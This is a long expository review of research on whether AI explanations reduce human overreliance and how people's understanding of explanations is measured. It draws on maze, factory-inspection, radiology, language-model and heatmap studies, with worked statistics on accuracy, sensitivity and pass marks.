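The maze experiments themselves come from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five studies with 731 people in all, using mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that usually picked the right exit 80% of the time. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

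p × v > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, v is the value of catching the mistake, and c is the cost of the check. A good explanation lowers c.

The results mostly fit this account. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in large, 50-by-50 mazes but made no clear difference in smaller ones, which people could solve with little trouble. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them took too much effort. Overreliance also fell when the reward for each correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In a small exploratory test, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

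The design favoured explanations because every wrong answer came with a visibly illegal path, whereas real systems often make mistakes for reasons that look good.

### Answers that a person can only partly check

Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum, from problems like the maze to outcomes that don't depend on anything the person or the AI can see. A drawing of 90% of the path through the maze would probably still help, since the person would have little left to solve. But if the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they didn't test this. People would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

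How far the same kind of explanation lets a reader check the AI's answer depends on the task. A highlighted sentence stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born, if the reader trusts the source. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the next paragraph may call the film terrible. Nothing in a loan application, highlighted or not, can settle whether the applicant will repay.

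Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of the tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people performed equally well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

This striking pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they had no independent measure of how long a check took. One of their five successes, a trivia study, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the studies without complementary performance because the AI outperformed top players. A fairer test would first measure how long checking takes and then predict where explanations will help.

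### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues tested explanations on two real inspection jobs, one at the Siemens plant and the other in radiology. The factory results come from 48 workers on one shift, after the researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The 48 workers made 9,600 assessments of 200 boards, 28 of which were defective. In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States examined 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed a lung lesion. In both experiments, a randomly chosen group saw a heatmap as well as the AI's score.

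Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty cases a person identifies and the share of sound cases they approve. It prevents someone from scoring well by approving everything.

| Average result | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
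| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy in both jobs without slowing people down. Factory workers took about five seconds per board with or without them. Those who had heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%, and 73% of them beat it individually. Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI. But everyone in both groups used AI, so the experiments don't establish complementary performance, which also requires a comparison with people working alone.

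The last row of the table is based on very few cases. The AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists' fall from 57.7% to 50.8% is therefore a difference of about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it in their main text.

#### Spotting wrong advice or just agreeing more

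People may overrule an AI less often because they have become better at recognising good advice, or because they have become more reluctant to disagree. Signal-detection theory separates these two possibilities. Call it a hit when someone overrules wrong advice and a false alarm when they overrule right advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person can't distinguish wrong advice from right.

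With scores alone, the factory workers had a hit rate of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, so d′ is 1.10 + 1.51, or about 2.6. With heatmaps, it rises to about 4.1. For the radiologists, it rises only from 0.8 to 0.9. Heatmaps mainly make the radiologists less ready to overrule the AI, so their false-alarm rate falls from 27.6% to 17.9% and their hit rate falls too. These d′ values are rough calculations from the published averages, not results from Senoner and colleagues. A proper analysis would need each person's answers, and the hit rates are unreliable because the AI was wrong in only five cases per experiment.

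On these figures, the heatmaps made factory workers much better at telling when the AI was wrong, but mainly made radiologists more likely to agree with it. Agreeing more often still raised their balanced accuracy, because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays and they had been overruling it too often.

Fok and Weld would not necessarily call this overreliance, because they prefer to judge reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better, not by how a particular case turned out. By that standard, a radiologist can reasonably defer to a more accurate system even if this occasionally leads to a mistake. But if a hospital employs radiologists to catch the system's mistakes, it gains little when they defer to it.

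#### Why looking settles one question and not the other

If the heatmap marked an empty socket, workers at Siemens could compare the board with their picture of a faultless one and see that a part was missing. This check takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues gave the same task to people recruited online, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers.

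The heatmap directs the radiologist to a shadow on a chest X-ray, but the shadow may be a lesion, a blood vessel, or a place where ribs overlap, and the X-ray may not contain enough information to tell which. The radiologist may need a CT scan to find out. This difference probably explains some of the contrast between the experiments, though they also differed in the AI's accuracy, the working conditions, and the consequences of a miss.

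Even on the boards, workers who looked for themselves sometimes judged wrongly. Workers with heatmaps missed about two of the 28 defects on average, yet they accepted hardly any of the AI's wrong verdicts. Nearly all the defects they missed must therefore have been on boards that the AI had correctly flagged, which the workers approved despite the warning and the heatmap.

Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, suggest that when nobody can check an AI's answer directly, the AI could also make related predictions that a person can check. For example, a system that looks for lesions might also estimate the patient's age from the same X-ray. If the estimate were wrong by 40 years, the radiologist would have reason to distrust the system's other output. A correct estimate would be weaker evidence that the other output is reliable, since a system can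 be good at one task and bad at the other.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give a fluent argument for almost any answer, and checking the argument may take as much work as answering the question. Links to sources give evidence for the answer, not the reason the system produced it, so they are not explanations in the sense used here. But Fok and Weld's theory implies that links should be more useful than such arguments for checking the answer, as long as the sources are good and people read them.

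*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 people. Each answered eight factual questions with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
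| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, while links to sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The benefit of links was modest, partly because 189 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

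Some explanations did contain the information needed to check the answer. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Checking the claim takes one division, which is about as easy as following a path through a maze, but most people still accepted the answer.

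In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a task more like office work. They had to check details, such as a study's main finding, that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs most closely related to the AI's answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

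The groups had similar overall accuracy, at 86%, 83% and 81% respectively, but differed much more in the kinds of mistakes they made. People with the language model's explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, although about 70% were correct. These averages imply that they caught about 40% of the errors, compared with roughly 74% for people with the article and 81% for those with the paragraphs. They were the fastest, averaging 25 seconds per correct judgment against 46 seconds with the article, and were as confident as the other groups.

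The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage because the people who received them could not open the article, and the researchers had told the model to justify its answer even if it was wrong. People with both an explanation and the source might do better. The paragraphs had a drawback too. People who saw them rejected some correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a summary.

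*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people could see evidence as well as an AI's verdict, and some also saw an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports results from what appears to be the same experiment, with 208 participants. They overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who said they relied more on the AI also tended to use its explanations more.

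#### Code that comes with its own tests

Code seems easy to check, because a programmer can run it. A language model can also add assertions, which are lines stating what should be true at that point in the code, such as that a list is in alphabetical order. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether such assertions were correct. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.

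A check can itself need checking. Suppose an office worker asks an AI for a program that calculates wages, and the AI includes a test for someone who worked 40 hours. The program passes the test but ignores overtime. The worker can easily run the test, but will notice the omission only if they know what the program should do. A certificate for a maze avoids this problem because everyone agrees on what counts as a valid path.

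*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes earlier studies of what people do in practice. In one, 22 professional analysts started by checking what the AI tool had done and, once something looked wrong, asked whether the results made sense. A plausible procedure could therefore hide a bad result. Findings are mixed on whether inspecting the data by eye catches errors or merely makes people overconfident.

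Showing the AI's work in separate steps may help workers check it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which people found mistakes more easily when a spreadsheet displayed the AI's calculation in separate helper columns. For example, a worker who can see hours, rate and overtime in different columns can check each with a calculator.

### How much an explanation could be worth

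When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be poor, or the decisions may have had little room to improve. Guo and colleagues use decision theory to separate these cases. They define a task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, and a score for each combination. For example, an inspector can approve or reject a board, the board can be sound or defective, and the inspector might earn one point for each correct decision.

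They then consider an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and uses them perfectly. R₀ is this decision-maker's average score with no information about the individual case, and Rₓ is the average score with all the information in the case, such as the whole photograph. The difference, Rₓ − R₀, is the most this decision-maker can gain by examining individual cases.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the AI's output adds nothing for this ideal decision-maker. Everything in the heatmap was already available from the photograph and the score. The heatmap helps real inspectors use information they would otherwise overlook. The researchers therefore recommend first measuring how people perform without the explanation, to see how much useful information they are missing, and then testing its effect.

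Senoner and colleagues' figures give a rough example. Someone who approved every board at Siemens would be right 86% of the time, so examining the boards can add at most 14 percentage points. The published averages imply that workers were right about 93% of the time with scores alone and nearly 99% with heatmaps, so the heatmaps added about five of the remaining seven points.

The same calculation gives an absurd result for radiology. Someone who called every X-ray clear would be right 86% of the time, more often than the radiologists, who were right about 71% of the time with scores and 79% with heatmaps. The number of correct answers is the wrong measure here because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The value of an explanation depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and researchers have to specify this before they can measure that value.

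Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's claim that a useful explanation must let people verify the answer. A warning that the AI is often unreliable doesn't help an inspector verify its answer about a particular board, but it may prompt the inspector to look harder and use knowledge the AI lacks. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though nobody can confirm that a review is fake from a few of its words. But random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with the reasons shown.

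In their reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues' reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments already reflected. A pilot study without explanations could have shown this in advance.

### Purposes other than a correct decision

Fok and Weld claim that faithfulness hardly matters when someone is making a single decision. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and construct an argument for it afterwards. If others can check the argument, it is useful even though it isn't how the person reached the conclusion. A list of all the numerical weights in a large model may be perfectly faithful but of no help. Their claim seems right for the circuit board, because if the heatmap marks an empty socket, the board is defective whatever caused the low score.

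But their claim applies only to isolated decisions, and they accept that faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what a system can do. An inspector uses the same system for hundreds of boards a day. The heatmaps from Kauffmann and colleagues' defect detector could have helped someone check individual products, but not predict how the detector would perform after a change in image processing.

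A broader objection is that explanations have purposes besides accurate decisions. Fok and Weld themselves mention finding faults in a model, auditing it, and learning from it. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* presents the case for judging explanations by their effect on decisions, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a system whose reasoning they can't review, however accurate it is. An explanation might then be worthwhile because it makes the radiologist willing to use the system.

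Another reader imagined an AI that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that the physics department treats women badly, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would then have made her decision worse by the AI's measure, the chance of regret. But she would also have learned something that matters to her and that the measure leaves out. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the measure omits something important.

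Faithfulness matters a lot for purposes like these. The same reader suggested that a loan officer might approve an applicant whom the AI had rejected, after learning that it expected the applicant to have less job security because of being trans. This would correct an unfair decision only if that expectation was the real reason for the rejection. If the AI had rejected the applicant because of unpaid debts, the officer would have approved a risky loan in the mistaken belief that the rejection was unfair.

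## How a person's understanding of an explanation is measured

People can make the right decision without understanding an explanation, so researchers have to test understanding directly. They use ratings, questions and prediction tasks, and the same person can score high on one and low on another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, grouped evaluations of explanations by who takes part. In application-grounded evaluation, people do a real job or part of one, as the Siemens inspectors did. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people simpler tasks, which costs less and lets researchers control conditions such as time pressure. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed score, such as the result of a deletion test. Doshi-Velez and Kim put prediction tasks in the human-grounded group, so a good result on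 a prediction task doesn't guarantee that a builder would understand the same explanation beside a moving beam.

Suppose the robot on the building site slows down and gives one reason, that visibility is below the minimum of 0.60. A researcher could test a builder's understanding in any of these ways:

| Method | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I understand why the robot slowed down." | Agreement from 1 to 5 |
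| Fact question | Which reading made the robot slow down: distance, load, speed or visibility? | Visibility |
| Forward simulation | Visibility is now 0.70 and every other reading is within its limit. Will the robot slow down or carry on? | Carry on |
| Counterfactual simulation | If you had stood two metres further back when visibility fell, would the robot still have slowed down? | Yes |
| Own words | What makes the robot slow down? | Marks for naming visibility and for saying that it has a minimum |
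| Missing information | Nobody was too close to the robot. True, false, or impossible to tell from its answer? | Impossible to tell |

### Asking people whether they understand

The best-known rating questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They defined satisfaction as the degree to which people feel they understand a system. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, and people rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. One statement is "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." Others concern whether the explanations are detailed enough, seem complete, and help the person judge when to trust the system.

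To develop the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a research meeting which statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, and dropped one that many found confusing. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Eight volunteers then rated explanations of things such as cruise control. They scored good explanations higher than deliberately bad ones, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level.

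Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid. Baer and colleagues, who adapted five of its statements, describe it as widely used but not psychometrically validated. Their caution seems right when the scale is used to measure comprehension, because none of the validation steps compared people's ratings with what they actually knew.

Consistent ratings can be a sign that a questionnaire fails to measure understanding separately from satisfaction. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), on explanations of an AI system that detects fake reviews, people rated satisfaction and understandability separately. A factor analysis found a correlation of about 0.99 between the two, so the questions about understanding added almost no information.

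A survey can record that people think they understand an explanation without testing whether they do. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules hospital nurses and explains a choice by working out what would have gone wrong otherwise. Merhout and Inclezan showed two of its explanations to 12 people and asked, "Does this explanation make sense?" Nine people said yes to each, and most of the others said yes after rereading. Most also rated their own understanding at 4 or 5 out of 5, but no question tested it.

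One explanation concerned a nurse called Howard, who was not given the day shift on 8 February. It stated that if he had worked that shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", and gave the example of a colleague, Yanni, who would have had to work nights against her preference. But the program hadn't examined all possible schedules. It had stopped after five seconds without a result and used the last schedule it had found. A note warned that other schedules might violate different policies, but not that one might violate none. All 12 people said that this explanation made sense, three of them after rereading, and nothing in the text could have alerted them to the problem. It would be more informative to ask people whether Howard could have the day shift if Yanni agreed to work nights. The researchers could have run the program to find the answer.

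### Fact questions and guessing

A fact question tests whether someone has taken in what an explanation states. The score is the share of correct answers, but people can often copy these from the explanation. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) used a less obvious version. Participants predicted an AI's decisions about parchments, then rated how far they agreed that each feature, such as colour or word count, had been relevant. An inspector could rate the relevance of a smudge, an empty socket and the colour of the board in the same way.

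Many fact questions are multiple choice, which can overstate understanding because people may guess, or recognise an answer they couldn't have given themselves. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore combined several formats in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They tested people's understanding of a dashboard they had built to help recruitment staff and job seekers check whether software suggests vacancies fairly to different groups. The test had nine items worth 12.5 points in total, with 16% of the marks for fact questions, 36% for predictions and 48% for explanations in people's own words. Multiple-choice questions had at least four options as well as "I don't know". The researchers adjusted the difficulty after a pilot, and two of them independently marked a tenth of the written answers to check that they agreed.

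One item was about the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a group receives suggestions divided by the rate for the most privileged group. Participants chose the meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a set of options, then defined the term in their own words with the options still on the screen. Before using the dashboard for its main tasks, 40 of the 70 participants chose the right option, but 16 of those 40 scored zero for their definition.

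The standard correction for guessing assumes that people either know the answer or pick an option at random:

corrected score = (right − wrong ÷ (k − 1)) ÷ total

Here k is the number of options, and "I don't know" counts as neither right nor wrong. With 40 right answers, 26 wrong ones and four options, the correction suggests that about 31 of the 70 people knew the answer. This is close to the 29 who gave a full definition, but only 18 of those 29 had also answered the multiple-choice question correctly, and the other 11 had missed it. The correction gave a plausible total for the group but did not identify which people had understood.

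The two formats also tested slightly different knowledge. A person could get full marks for writing that the ratio compares a group with the most privileged one, without showing that they could interpret a ratio of 0.75.

### Predicting what the system will do

In forward simulation, people predict the system's output for new cases. The score is

accuracy = predictions that match the system's output ÷ all predictions

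The system's output counts as the right answer even when the system is wrong. If a smudge causes the system to give a defect-free circuit board a low score, an inspector who predicts a low score is correct.

Baer and colleagues gave their 200 participants 20 training trials and 20 test trials each. In every trial, the participant saw a curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether the AI would label the curve A or B. Participants saw the AI's label after each prediction in training but not in the test, since they could otherwise have learned from the labels or copied them.

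Even when the label is hidden, the explanation can give it away. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the task, people see a new case together with its explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that this can make the task trivial, because some explanations, such as LIME's, include the predicted output. The Siemens heatmaps would cause the same problem, since a bright patch marks a suspected defect, which suggests a low score. Baer and colleagues avoided it by using heatmaps that showed only which part of the curve mattered. Participants still had to see whether that part was a peak, which meant A, or a valley, which meant B.

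Hase and Bansal instead showed explanations only during training, as did Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants had to work out how the system behaved and then apply that knowledge without help. This tests memory as well as understanding, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 training examples.

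People can also score well because they know the subject. An experienced inspector could predict most of an accurate system's verdicts just by looking for faults. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gave the true answer would then score only 50%.

#### Comparing people with and without explanations

People learn something about a system just from seeing examples of its outputs. To find out what explanations add, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same examples without them:

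gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If accuracy is 60% without explanations and 75% with them, the gain is 15 percentage points. Colin and colleagues instead divide the second figure by the first, which gives 1.25. Mayne and colleagues measure the share of errors removed, which is 37.5%. A rise from 80% to 95% is also 15 points, but it gives a ratio of only 1.19 and removes 75% of errors. A gain is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report both accuracies.

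Hase and Bansal tested the same students before and after they saw explanations. This prevents differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but students may improve partly through practice. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and avoided practice effects by assigning different people to each condition. One group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of each image, whether or not the model had used them. Because any heatmap might encourage people to look more carefully, this group helped the researchers separate that effect from the value of the explanation.

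### Predicting the effect of a change

In counterfactual simulation, people know the system's output for one case and consider how a change to that case would affect it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what they would change to get a different output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this approach by having the person edit one attribute, and the person succeeds if the AI's output changes. Hase and Bansal made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to do with many cases. For example, an inspector might predict whether wiping off a smudge would raise a board's score above 90.

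Participants can see the original output and its explanation, as long as these don't reveal the output for the edited case. Hase and Bansal chose edits that changed the output half the time, so that someone who always predicted "no change" would score 50%.

A person can understand an explanation and still make a wrong prediction, because the explanation itself may be wrong about the AI. Suppose a heatmap omits a smudge that lowered the AI's score. An inspector who reads the heatmap correctly will wrongly predict that wiping off the smudge won't change the score. The definitions in *Rules or Weights?* allow researchers to compare a person's prediction with both the AI's output and the output that the explanation implies. If the prediction matches only the implied output, the person understood the explanation, but the explanation was unfaithful to the AI.

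Some explanations don't imply what the model would do in a changed case. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators identify and exclude such cases. The score, called simulation precision, is the share of the remaining cases in which the model does what the explanation implied. This score tests the explanation more than the reader's understanding of it. A builder who says "I can't tell" when a robot's explanation doesn't cover a new situation may still have understood the explanation.

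### Describing the rule in one's own words

People sometimes predict well without being able to say how, or while believing in the wrong rule. Researchers can check for this by asking participants to describe the rule. Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI had used, and two researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and no pattern. They agreed on 173 of the 200 answers before discussing the rest. Some participants wrote only that the AI had looked at the highlighted areas. Someone who gives that answer has noticed the heatmap but might not know what pattern the AI used there.

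Written answers can underestimate people who understand a rule but have trouble putting it into words. People can also score badly because the explanation they were shown was poor. Some of Baer and colleagues' heatmaps were deliberately misplaced, so a participant could accurately describe what the heatmap highlighted and still get the rule wrong.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest comparing a person's account with an expert's and counting the ideas the two have in common. In one expert's short account of cruise control, they found ten concepts and seven relations between them, such as that the magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A quicker alternative is to give people a flawed explanation and ask them to find the mistakes. For instance, a builder could read that the robot slowed because of low visibility, which is right, and that it will speed up once everyone steps back, which is wrong.

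Some researchers recommend measuring a person's understanding with more than one method, because the results often differ. In one study they cite, people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

### Asking about what the explanation leaves out

People may also read too much into an explanation, as some did with the credit-card score curve. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with 200 people and four types of explanation for a model that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of the statements was true.

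One explanation was a bar chart of how important each health measurement was to the model. The chart showed which measurement mattered most, but not whether a higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk, so the correct response to a statement about that direction was "cannot infer". A similar test item for an inspector would be "The brightest patch marks the most serious fault".

People who understand nothing may also choose "cannot infer", so questions with that correct answer work only alongside others that the explanation does answer. Xuan and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, which helps distinguish a firm misconception from a hesitant guess. The researchers used models simple enough to explain exactly, so a wrong answer couldn't be due to an unfaithful explanation.

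### Deciding whether one worker has passed

Most of these tests compare groups. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, enough to estimate each group's average accuracy to within about five percentage points. But an employer deciding whether one builder may work beside a robot has only that builder's answers. On a 20-question test, someone who answers 80% of such questions correctly in the long run could easily score anywhere from 13 to 19.

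If the questions are equally hard and independent of one another, the chance of reaching a pass mark of m out of n is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = m to x = n

where p is the person's true accuracy and C(n, x) is the number of ways to get exactly x questions right. For questions with two options, this gives:

| Test | Guessing (50%) | True accuracy of 65% | True accuracy of 80% |
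|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, pass mark 8 | 5% | 26% | 68% |
| 20 questions, pass mark 15 | 2% | 25% | 80% |
| 40 questions, pass mark 28 | under 1% | 31% | 96% |

Nearly a third of workers whose true accuracy is 80% fail the ten-question test. About 20% of them would fail a 20-question test, and about 4% a 40-question test. Raising the pass mark on the 20-question test from 15 to 16 would cut a guesser's chance of passing to 0.6%, but only 63% of workers at 80% accuracy would then pass. An employer has to decide which mistake is worse. On a building site, retraining a competent worker is usually less harmful than sending someone who guessed to work near a moving beam.

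How much a pass means also depends on how many of the people tested understand the robot. Suppose only 10 of 100 workers understand it well enough to be right 80% of the time, and the other 90 guess. On the ten-question test, about seven of the 10 would pass, along with about five of the guessers. With 20 questions, about eight of the 10 and two of the guessers would pass. Retakes also help guessers. A guesser given three attempts at different ten-question tests has about a 16% chance of passing at least one.

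A low pass mark may be good enough for recruiting participants to a study. Verheyden and colleagues screened people who said they worked in recruitment with five four-option questions about the field, and accepted anyone who got at least three right. Someone who guessed every answer had a 10.35% chance of passing. A few guessers would make a study's results somewhat less precise, but using the same standard to license workers would allow about one guesser in ten to work beside a robot.

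These calculations may overstate how informative a test is. Ten questions about visibility reveal little about whether a builder understands the rules on distance, and people who know one rule will tend to get all the questions about it right. A test also needs questions on situations, even rare ones, where a misunderstanding would be dangerous. And 80% accuracy may be too low, since a builder at that level would wrongly predict one in five of the robot's responses.

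### Language models as test-takers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use software instead. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains algorithms on explanations and then gives them the same kinds of test as people, to identify promising explanations. It also compares the algorithms' results with those of human participants. More recent studies use language models. Mayne and colleagues had models predict one another's answers, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses counterfactual simulation to compare language models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words.

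A language model may be able to predict the answers without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that identifies people's professions from short biographies. The classifiers were wrong on half the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct category would score 50%. One language model scored above 70% on several datasets when it was given only the task and the category names, with none of the classifier's outputs or explanations. To score that high, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because some texts lead both systems to the same wrong answer.

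Adding explanations usually improved the predictions only slightly, and one of the four language models tested did not follow this pattern. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly solved the classification task themselves, though they note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused. Explanations helped most on a harder task, distinguishing similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

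Researchers had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model would have to learn what each label meant. Poché and colleagues showed a flaw in this method with a mock explanation that only matched each label to its real name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon". The mock explanation contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it outscored all the genuine explanations of the same type because the language model could classify the texts itself once it knew the names.

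They recommend including a mock explanation like this as a comparison, using several language models, and testing more cases in which the classifier is wrong. Testing more of these cases matters for human test-takers too, since an experienced inspector can also predict a low score from an empty socket without looking at the heatmap. But a language model doesn't have to absorb an explanation in ten seconds or remember it at the end of a shift, so its score can't show that a worker would understand the explanation.

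## What comprehension tests have found

Explanations have helped people predict an AI system's behavior in some experiments and made no difference in others. Even where they helped on average, many participants did little better than chance. Most of these participants were people paid to take part in online studies, not inspectors or builders answering questions about a system they use.

### Heatmaps that help with one task and not another

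In 2022, Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heatmap with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones.

In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last test, people who had trained without heatmaps correctly predicted 63% of the model's labels, and those who had trained with the most helpful kind of heatmap predicted 84%. In another task, which used leaves from two plant families, the figures were 79% without heatmaps and 86% with the best kind. None of the heatmaps helped with the remaining task, in which the model often confused two species of fox.

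Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. A heatmap that highlights snow behind a dog is easy to interpret, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still have to work out whether the model is responding to their length, shape or colour. Heatmaps did help least where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike, but this pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

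Heatmaps that did better on a deletion test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. But the six methods' maps also differed in appearance, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

### When the heatmap partly misses the cause

Baer and colleagues could isolate that effect because they controlled how much each heatmap overlapped with the peak or valley that determined the AI's label. This peak or valley took up 30 of the curve's 200 points. The rest of the curve had random bumps of about the same size, so people needed the heatmap to find it. To make a heatmap less accurate, the researchers shifted it sideways so that part of it covered the irrelevant bumps beside the peak or valley. The 200 participants came from Prolific, another paid online platform, and had at least a bachelor's degree.

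The table shows how each group did on the 20 test predictions and how many people could name the feature the AI had used.

| Overlap of heatmap with the true cause | Mean prediction accuracy | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps had learned almost nothing. People with fully correct heatmaps did better on average, but some clustered at high accuracy and others near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which a guesser would hardly ever do. The median was 70%, so some people must have scored between the two clusters. Those who learned did so quickly, since the group's average was clearly above chance by the seventh training trial.

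Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned the rule. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 predictions right. An employer who knew only that average accuracy had fallen from 69% to 54% might not realize that the high scorers had disappeared, and might assume that everyone had done slightly worse.

#### What the 85% result leaves open

The researchers had decided beforehand that a loss of ten percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, would matter. The 85% group scored 6.6 points lower than the 100% group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss of about three predictions in 20. Two statistical tests, one for any drop in accuracy and one to rule out a drop of more than ten points, were both inconclusive, so the results don't establish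 that 85% is good enough.

Accuracy fell by another 8.1 points between 85% and 70% overlap, and then by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explanations stop helping below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But the 70% group was already within five points of chance, so accuracy could hardly fall further unless the heatmaps systematically led people to the wrong label. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same figures.

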